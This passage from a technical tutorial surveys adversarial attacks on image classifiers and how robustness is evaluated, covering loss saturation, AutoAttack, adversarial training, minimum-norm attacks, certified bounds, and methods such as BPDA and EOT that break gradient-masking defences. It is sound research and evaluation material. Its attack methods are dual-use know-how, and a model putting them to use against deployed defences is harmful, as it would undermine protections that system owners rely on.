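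Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds every other by at least 110. Each wrong class then has probability at most e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. (It already rounds p_y to exactly 1 at a gap of about 17.) Every coordinate of the gradient is then exactly zero, as is its sign, so PGD stays where it started.

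A network can have a large gap between its logits without being more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 10 turns a gap of 11 into 110 and leaves every prediction unchanged. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were almost all zero. PGD became much more effective against it when they divided the logits by a constant. Without this rescaling, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy only reduced the network's accuracy from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. Using a different loss reduced it to 41.16%.

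One alternative is the logit margin, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced:

margin loss = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

It is positive exactly when the network is wrong, and its gradient contains no probabilities that could vanish. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, though, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

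DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Neither adding a constant to all the logits nor multiplying them by a positive one changes its value. The second-largest logit would not do in the denominator, because the ratio would then equal −1 for every correctly classified input and give the attacker no slope. For three classes, with the correct one first:

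| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 6 | 0.051 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 120, 90, 60 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −30 | −0.5 |

Croce and Hein compared all three losses on 43 networks that researchers had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy was as follows, with lower numbers meaning a stronger attack:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
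| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The table shows the fixed-step attack that most often did best among the six tried. Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5.5 points, while using the adaptive step size lowered it by 1 to 2. The margin and DLR losses performed similarly on average, but on single networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

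The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong class. An untargeted attack tends to push the input toward whichever class the model currently ranks second, even if another is easier to reach. A targeted attack raises the logit of one chosen class relative to that of the correct class, and the attacker repeats it for several classes. On one CIFAR-10 defence, untargeted Auto-PGD with five restarts left accuracy at 48.96%, and trying nine target classes lowered it to 37.29%.

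### AutoAttack

Since no single loss or search method worked on every network, Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail. They ran it on 49 published networks without random components and compared the results with the robust accuracy that the original papers had reported:

| Part | Method | Networks where it beat the original evaluation | Largest shortfall against the best part |
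|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | One untargeted run | 21 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Nine target classes | 45 | Under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | Minimum-norm attack, nine target classes | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients | 17 | 70 points |

Together, AutoAttack's four parts found a lower accuracy than the original paper in 48 of the 49 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that used 180 restarts. The 89-point shortfall comes from a network on which Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack was the strongest part on MNIST, where it found a lower accuracy than the original evaluation for all nine networks.

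Researchers still use AutoAttack as the standard test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. But like any attack, it gives only an upper limit on a network's true robustness.

Most of AutoAttack's strength on adversarially trained networks comes from the nine targeted runs, which are also expensive. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, looked for a single run that does nearly as well. Their simplest variant uses cross-entropy in the initialization phase, because it provides strong early gradients, and then switches to DLR. An extended variant, A+, adds a few steps that push each image away from its tenth most likely class before the ordinary DLR search begins. They tested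 these on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.44%, at 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Correctly classified images fooled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 24.0% | 272 s |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 68.23% | 26.2% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 26.8% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 27.0% | 275 s |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 27.2% | 1,938 s |

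A+ closed about five sixths of the gap between the plain DLR attack and the targeted one in a seventh of the targeted attack's time. The order of the losses matters, since starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy left accuracy at 69.55%. On the other networks tested, A+ came within 0.7 points of the targeted attack, though it was sometimes less than twice as fast.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest adding their variants to AutoAttack, but that would change little. When the targeted attack runs as well, the combined accuracy is 67.25% with A+ and 67.27% with plain DLR. A+ is more useful as a quick test on its own. They evaluated it only on networks from the adversarial training literature, so how well it works against defences with misleading gradients is unknown.

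### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues describe a robust classifier as the solution to a problem with two opposing parts:

minimize over θ the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y)

The inner maximization is the attack on one image, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. Each step of this procedure, called adversarial training, runs PGD on a batch of images with the parameters fixed, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. If training made the inner maximum small for every input, no attack within the budget could succeed.

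The parameter update treats δ as a constant, although the worst δ changes whenever θ does. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If J is continuously differentiable and δ* is the only maximizer, then

∂/∂θ [max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y)] = ∂J/∂θ evaluated at δ*

A small change in δ* has no first-order effect, because δ* already maximizes the loss that the learner minimizes. A poisoner usually can't use this shortcut, because the poisoner's objective differs from that loss. Real networks don't quite meet the conditions, since ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Even so, the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

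Adversarial training with seven PGD steps requires about eight gradient computations per weight update instead of one. It also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn the task from clean images.

Training on single-step examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014, takes much less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, networks trained this way had no robustness to PGD and also did poorly on clean images. A single step from the original image produces a very restricted set of perturbations, and the network can learn to handle these without becoming robust to others. For instance, if the full step overshoots, training on its end point does not protect the network against harmful perturbations between the original image and that point.

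When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the allowed set, so one step finds nearly the same examples as PGD. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, used this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with ε = 4/255. They trained on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Also using three steps in the first stage doubled that stage's computation and left accuracy under a 20-step attack unchanged at 52.5%. Using only one step in the second stage lowered accuracy to 50.6%.

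### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ was 73.71%, from a large 2024 network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. A normally trained network on the list scores 0.0%.

| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
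|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, largest model | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. Its best CIFAR-10 version reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the method lowered this to 73.10%. Another defence on the list fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on adversarial examples computed on the network it was built from. The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

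That ImageNet figure comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The survey does not include the one-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on more than a billion web images. That model's 2024 result of 71.0% is the highest on ImageNet at this budget, and it used about twelve times as much computation as the previous record holder.

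These networks also lose accuracy on clean images. At these budgets, Bunzel finds an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet relative to normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The CIFAR-10 estimate is rough because more than half of its comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63% at 8/255, but on a different test. Their network of coupled oscillators never trained on adversarial examples. The oscillators start in random states, so the same image can produce different outputs. Habibi and colleagues therefore used a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random runs, and they caution that the result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. Their network is also less accurate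 on clean images than the large adversarially trained ones.

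## Finding the smallest perturbation that works

PGD and AutoAttack need a chosen ε. A minimum-norm attack instead solves

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, such that the model gives x + δ a label other than y and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that once an evaluator has a distance for every test image, they can find the accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose distance exceeds it, whereas they would have to rerun a fixed-budget attack for each ε.

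### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Let the score be f(x) = w · x + b, positive when the model is right, and ignore the limits on pixel values for the moment. By Hölder's inequality, as before, a change δ lowers the score by at most ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ. The distance to the boundary is therefore

f(x) / ‖w‖_q

With weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, this gives:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w | Distance | Smallest change |
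|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Each change brings the score to zero, and a slightly larger one flips the prediction. The ℓ0 distance is 1 because a large enough change to either coordinate alone can do this.

A neural network has no such formula because its decision boundary is curved. The constraint that the label must change also has no useful derivative. The main solvers differ in how they replace that constraint.

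### Penalties and repeated linearization

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. They chose a target class t and minimized c‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, t), keeping the pixels within their valid range. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients and allows limits on each variable. A larger c gives a smaller perturbation, but if c is too large, the label doesn't change. They therefore repeated the optimization with different values of c to find the smallest perturbation that changed the label. The method would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it is only an approximation.

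Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used the linear formula directly. DeepFool replaces the network by its linear approximation at the current point, jumps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it computes the distance to each rival class k,

|f_k − f_y| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_y‖_q

and moves toward the nearest one. In one dimension this is Newton's method for finding a root. Take the score x² − 2 and start at x = 2. The score is 2 and the slope is 4, so the first jump lands at 1.5. The next two land at about 1.4167 and 1.4142, while the true boundary is at √2. The points approach the boundary without ever crossing it, which explains why DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02.

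DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation in high dimensions. Each jump is the shortest one from the current point, not from the original image, so the sum of the jumps can be longer than necessary. In 2015 it still did well on one CIFAR-10 network, where its average ℓ2 perturbation was 2.3% of the length of the image, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about a second per image on a laptop, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. The comparison with the sign method is somewhat unfair, because a sign step is the best linear step for ℓ∞ and the experiment measured ℓ2.

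A year later Carlini and Wagner returned to penalties in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their ℓ2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, 0)

The penalty is a targeted version of the margin loss. It is zero when class t has the highest logit, so only the distance matters then. In the linear example, where the penalty is max(10 + w · δ, 0), the attack fails if c is too small. With c = 0.5, the best δ is (−0.75, −1), which leaves the score at 3.75. For any c of at least 0.8, the best δ is exactly (−1.2, −1.6).

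In a network, a very large c is harmful because the first steps then follow the quickest drop in the penalty, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find roughly the smallest c that works. In their tests on MNIST, this c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. They also compared seven penalties, and the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best. Penalties built from class probabilities did badly because no single c suits the whole search. In their measurements, the gradient could be about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and about 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large at the end.

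To keep the pixels valid, the attack optimizes a new variable v and sets

x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

which lies between 0 and 1 whatever v is. The obvious alternative, clipping after each step, interferes with optimizers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective has a different drawback: a pixel that has gone past its limit gets a derivative of zero and can stay stuck there. With the best penalty, however, all three methods gave similar results.

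| Average ℓ2 distance | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

The improvement has a price, as the attack takes 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier ℓ2 attacks.

The same method fails for ℓ∞ because ‖δ‖∞ has a nonzero derivative only for the largest coordinate. Gradient descent shrinks that coordinate while another grows past it, then shrinks the second while the first grows back. Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every coordinate that exceeds a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% each time all the coordinates are below it.

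### Budgets that change during the run

Searching for c means solving the whole problem many times for each image. Later attacks avoid this by changing the perturbation budget ε while they run. Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN) takes an ordinary gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to length ε, which it lowers after a success and raises after a failure. DDN works only for ℓ2, but Pintor and colleagues extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN).

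FMN alternates between two updates. The update of ε has three cases:

- Until the attack has found an adversarial example, ε is the current length of δ plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, L/‖∇L‖_q, where L is the margin loss with its sign reversed.
- If the current point is adversarial, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, and never exceeds the smallest successful perturbation so far.
- If the current point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

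The attack then updates δ with a projected gradient step on L, keeping its norm within the new ε. For the linear classifier above, the first estimate of ε, 0 + 10/5 = 2, is already correct. In a network, ε oscillates around the distance to the boundary. With γ = 0.05, a successful ε of 2 drops to 1.9, and if that fails it rises to 1.995. Both γ and the step size shrink over the run, so the oscillations die down while the point moves along the boundary, closer to the original input.

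Pintor and colleagues found that FMN produced smaller perturbations in less time than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and matched the best ℓ2 attacks. *HO-FMN* (2024) splits FMN into interchangeable parts, so an evaluator can tune the loss, the optimizer and the step schedule.

### Counting changed pixels

The ℓ0 count provides no gradient, because it stays the same when a changed pixel moves a little further and jumps when a pixel returns to its original value. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient on all instances. An attacker who wants to use gradients needs a smooth substitute for the count.

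Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count by

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A pixel that changes by 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, one that changes by 0.01 contributes 0.09, and an unchanged pixel contributes nothing. So the sum is close to the true count of changed pixels when changes are large or zero, and its slope pushes small changes toward zero.

Small changes rarely reach exactly zero, though. When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth count alone, the attack altered every input a little. σ-zero therefore resets every change below a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. σ-zero raises it while the point is adversarial, to make the perturbation sparser, and lowers it when the point isn't. It also divides each gradient by its largest component, so the step size doesn't depend on the scale of the loss.

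In tests on CIFAR-10 images, each colour channel of a pixel counted as a separate input. On one adversarially trained network, σ-zero changed a median of 11 inputs, FMN 26 and a boundary attack 16. The boundary attack starts from an image of another class and moves along the decision boundary. On an ImageNet network, σ-zero needed 13 changes and the boundary attack 14, but σ-zero took 2.8 seconds per image and the boundary attack took 205.

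### Accuracy as a curve

Suppose that an attack has found a distance d(x) for every test image, with d(x) = 0 for images that the model already misclassifies. The robustness curve is

ρ(ε) = the share of test images with d(x) > ε

A model's accuracy under attack, plotted against the perturbation budget ε, starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A leaderboard that ranks models at one budget uses a single point on each model's curve.

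For example, two models tested on five images might have minimum adversarial distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 for model A, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 for model B. At ε = 0.5, model A has 60% robust accuracy and model B has 100%. At ε = 1, model A has 40% and model B has 0%. If a report includes only one of these budgets, the choice of ε determines which model appears more robust.

The area under the whole curve doesn't depend on a chosen ε. It equals the average distance, which is 0.8 for A and 0.68 for B. But an average gives a lot of weight to the few images that are hardest to attack, and a user who expects only small perturbations may care more about the left end of the curve.

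### How close attacks come to the best known

The same area can rank attacks on a fixed model. A stronger attack finds shorter distances and so produces a lower curve. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues combined all the attacks they tested by keeping the shortest distance that any of them found for each image. They then scored each attack by its optimality:

(ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area for the combination)

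where ε₀ is the budget at which the combination reduces accuracy to zero. If clean accuracy is 100%, ε₀ is 2, and the areas are 1.2 and 1.0, the attack scores 0.8/1.0, or 80%.

They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the original authors, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Every attack had at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They count 815 experiments in total, although their breakdown by norm and data set adds up to only 650. On CIFAR-10, the results for three of the norms were:

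| Norm | Best | Runner-up | Lowest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% | Auto-PGD in the ART library, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | Iterated gradient steps in ART, 22.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% | Boundary attack in Foolbox, 32% |

PDPGD adjusts the perturbation and the penalty weight together. For ℓ0, σ-zero scored highest at 98.4%, followed by FMN at 85.3%. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, but it did well when Cinà and colleagues turned it into a minimum-norm attack by searching over ε.

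A defence can look strong because its developers tested it with the wrong library's version of an attack. Auto-PGD ranks both near the top and at the bottom for ℓ1 because the ART version makes five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its passes at large budgets and never reached the smaller ones. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original Auto-PGD code scored 36.2% with cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 95.9% with the DLR loss. One library's DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and another's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed during projection.

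Nearly all the best attacks normalize the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues used default settings throughout, and they cut the Carlini-Wagner attack from its usual 10,000 steps per value of c to fit the limit, which probably hurt its ranking. The researchers who led σ-zero and FMN also worked on the benchmark, so independent replication of those two results would be useful. No attack scored 100%, so even the best one missed some smaller perturbations that another attack found.

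### Building ensembles from minimum-norm attacks

That last result suggests combining attacks, but running all of them takes a lot of compute. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues look for the combination that comes closest to matching the full pool within a limited number of queries (forward and backward passes) per image.

Their pool contains seven solvers, including FMN, DDN, σ-zero and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε as FMN does. Most solvers can run from random starting points, and all of them can target particular wrong classes. They build the ensemble greedily, starting with no attacks. At each step, they consider giving any one attack more queries, in blocks of 100, and make the change with the largest gain in average optimality per added query. They stop when the budget runs out or no change helps. Because allocations only grow,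 the ensemble for 4,000 queries is contained in those for 8,000 and 12,000, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend it later.

Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The table shows on how many of these 13 their ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, first by the optimality of the whole curve and then by robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε:

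| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual ε, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries on these networks in ℓ2 to test a single ε. The largest gain at the usual ε was on an ImageNet network that had 20.3% robust accuracy in ℓ2 under AutoAttack. The ensemble lowered this to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. In ℓ∞, where researchers have refined attacks the most, AutoAttack remained stronger at the usual ε by 0.2 points on average.

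The whole-curve comparison puts AutoAttack at a disadvantage. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε for each network and drew straight lines between the results. The results at the usual ε don't have this problem, and they support the advantage in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

### How far the rankings move

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the ranks of 17 of the 20 defences changed by at least five places across the budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places. Some of these changes mean little, because a difference of a few images out of the 1,000 tested can change the order of models whose curves nearly coincide.

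Other reversals are substantial. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained in ℓ∞ has 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together has 58.9%. Their curves cross beyond that budget, and the second network is slightly ahead when the comparison covers the whole range of budgets. The choice of norm affects the ranking at least as much. The CIFAR-10 network that ranks first over the whole ℓ∞ curve ranks only sixteenth of 20 in ℓ2.

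Their measure for ranking defences divides the area under a network's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical model, which gets the best distance any defence achieved on each image. Adding a better defence would therefore lower the other defences' scores. They use only gradient-based attacks, so a network with misleading gradients could rank too high.

### Proving that no smaller perturbation exists

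An adversarial example at distance d proves only that the true minimum is at most d. Every robustness curve computed from attacks therefore lies on or above the true curve, and more queries can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation by rejecting a new defence immediately if its curve after 4,000 queries is below an old defence's curve after 12,000. But the old defence's curve is also an upper bound, so a stronger attack could still reverse the order.

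A lower bound requires a proof that covers every perturbation within some radius. Exact verification is possible in principle for a ReLU network, because the network is linear once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, and a linear program can then decide whether an ℓ∞ perturbation within ε changes the label. But if 30 units could be either active or inactive within ε, there are up to 2³⁰ combinations to check, or about a billion. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of such units.

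Faster methods compute a guaranteed range for every unit, layer by layer. In the linear example, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 can lower the score by at most 7, from 10 to 3, which proves the prediction safe. With hidden units, the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, both compute ReLU(x), and the score is 1 + h₁ − h₂, which is always 1. If x can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, each unit also ranges from 0 to 2. Treating these ranges separately gives a lower bound of 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so the proof fails even though no adversarial example exists.

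CROWN-IBP combines such ranges with tighter linear bounds. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses it to certify CIFAR-10 images. An image passes at a given radius only if the lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class is positive.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

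R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by r. This lowers the probability of class A the most when a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the images classified as A from the rest. Even then, the probability of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and by the same argument the probability of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two bounds are equal at r = R. The argument doesn't depend on the attacker's method or the network's gradients.

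In practice, an evaluator has to estimate p_A by sampling, and the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is common. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that when p_A exceeds one half, this radius is never larger than the one from the full formula above, because p_B is at most 1 − p_A. The two are equal in the example, but if p_B were 0.05, the full formula would give 0.73 and the simpler one would still give 0.64.

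To keep the guarantee valid, the evaluator replaces p_A with a lower confidence bound, which limits the radius even if the network classifies every noisy copy correctly. With 10,000 samples, a permitted error probability of 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the limit is about 0.80. Ten times as many samples raise it only to about 0.95. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

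The result also depends on the norm. In an image with 3,072 inputs, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.64 can change every input by about 2.9/255. The certificate therefore covers all ℓ∞ perturbations up to that size, but not all those within the usual budget of 8/255.

### The gap between the bounds

With other kinds of noise, smoothing can certify ℓ1 distances. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the following certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

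| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, a method from 2020 | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing, 2026 | 84.3% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 76.1% |

The newer method computes the effect of the noise from a local linear approximation of the network instead of by sampling. Its figures are proven for the real network only if there is a bound on the approximation's error. Otherwise they are estimates, and the older method's row is a more reliable indication of what can be proven with smoothing.

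Robustness looks much higher when measured by attacks than by proofs. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist ℓ1 attacks had 51.7% robust accuracy at an ℓ1 budget of 12, after 12,000 queries per image. Smoothing with uniform noise certifies only 29.2% at a quarter of that budget. Because these are different classifiers, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from attacks missing adversarial examples and how much from overly cautious proofs. For a single classifier, true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack, and only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow that range.

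## When the gradient is missing or misleading

Few networks of practical size come with a proof, so most claims of robustness rest on attacks that failed. An attack can fail because the budget contains no adversarial example, or because the gradient led the search nowhere. Researchers call the second case gradient masking: adversarial examples still exist, but the model's gradients are useless for finding them. Four things can go wrong:

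- The model contains a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.
- The model makes random choices, so each gradient describes only one of many possible models.
- The model puts its input through a long computation, along which the derivative shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.
- The gradient is correct, but it belongs to the wrong objective.

A saturated loss has much the same effect as a step function, but rescaling the logits usually cures it.

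### A model that rounds its input

If a defender of the earlier two-feature classifier, with w = (2, −1), rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before computing the score, the input (1, 1) still has a score of 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can move it to (0.6, 1.4), which rounds to (0.5, 1.5) and has a score of −0.5, so an adversarial example exists. PGD can't find it from (1, 1) because rounding is flat except at its jumps, so the exact gradient is (0, 0) and PGD never changes the input.

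Now suppose that the attacker rounds as usual when computing the score, but treats rounding as the identity when computing the derivative. The gradient of the loss then has the signs (−, +), as it did before the defender added the rounding. With steps of 0.1, the attack succeeds at the third step:

| Step | Input | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1.1) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1 |
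| 2 | (0.8, 1.2) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1 |
| 3 | (0.7, 1.3) | (0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for attacking defended classifiers. The attacker finds a differentiable function that approximates the layer whose gradient is missing or misleading, runs the real layer in the forward pass, and uses the substitute's derivative in the backward pass. For a preprocessor that returns nearly the same image it received, such as JPEG compression, the substitute can be the identity function.

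The substitute has to resemble the real layer closely enough for its slope to point roughly the right way. If a defence turned every image into its negative, using the identity as the substitute would give the gradient the wrong sign at every pixel. The forward pass should still use the real layer. In the example, an attacker who left out the rounding would compute a score of 0.1 at the third step and conclude that the model was still right. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against one defence and far weaker against another. Because each step is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

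### Averaging over random choices

Some defences resize the image at random or switch off random neurons. A gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next, so the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from k samples:

∇ E[J(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇J(tᵢ(x))

where t is the random transformation. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose that one coordinate of the gradient varies from draw to draw following a normal distribution, with a standard deviation five times its mean. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 10 draws 74%, and an average of 100 draws 98%.

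EOT works if the attacker can sample transformations from the same distribution as the defence, each draw has a usable derivative, and one perturbation can fool the model on most draws. The attacker doesn't need to know which draw the defence will use. If the transformation is random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA.

One 2018 defence randomly resized each ImageNet image and padded it with zeros at random positions. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy against their strongest attack and considered it computationally impossible to attack over more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues did so with EOT and lowered the accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence dropped random neurons, and its developers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that averaged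 ten gradients at each step lowered its accuracy to 0% as well.

### Long computations

A purifier cleans up the image before the classifier receives it, often through many rounds of optimization or denoising. The chain rule multiplies the derivative by one factor per round. If every factor is 0.8, a hundred rounds shrink the derivative to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its size. If every factor is 1.2, they enlarge it 80 million times. (A poisoner who differentiates through a whole training run faces the same problem.)

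BPDA avoids the long computation if the purifier returns roughly what it received. The attacker can also change variables. Suppose the purifier g always returns an image from some set and leaves images already in that set unchanged. If a differentiable function h generates images in the set, the attacker can write x = h(z) and search over z. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker doesn't need the purifier's derivative.

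Defense-GAN replaces each digit image with a similar one from a generative network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The attack failed in practice because the defense's search for a similar image is imperfect and altered the examples. The researchers then used BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

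### Nine defences from one conference

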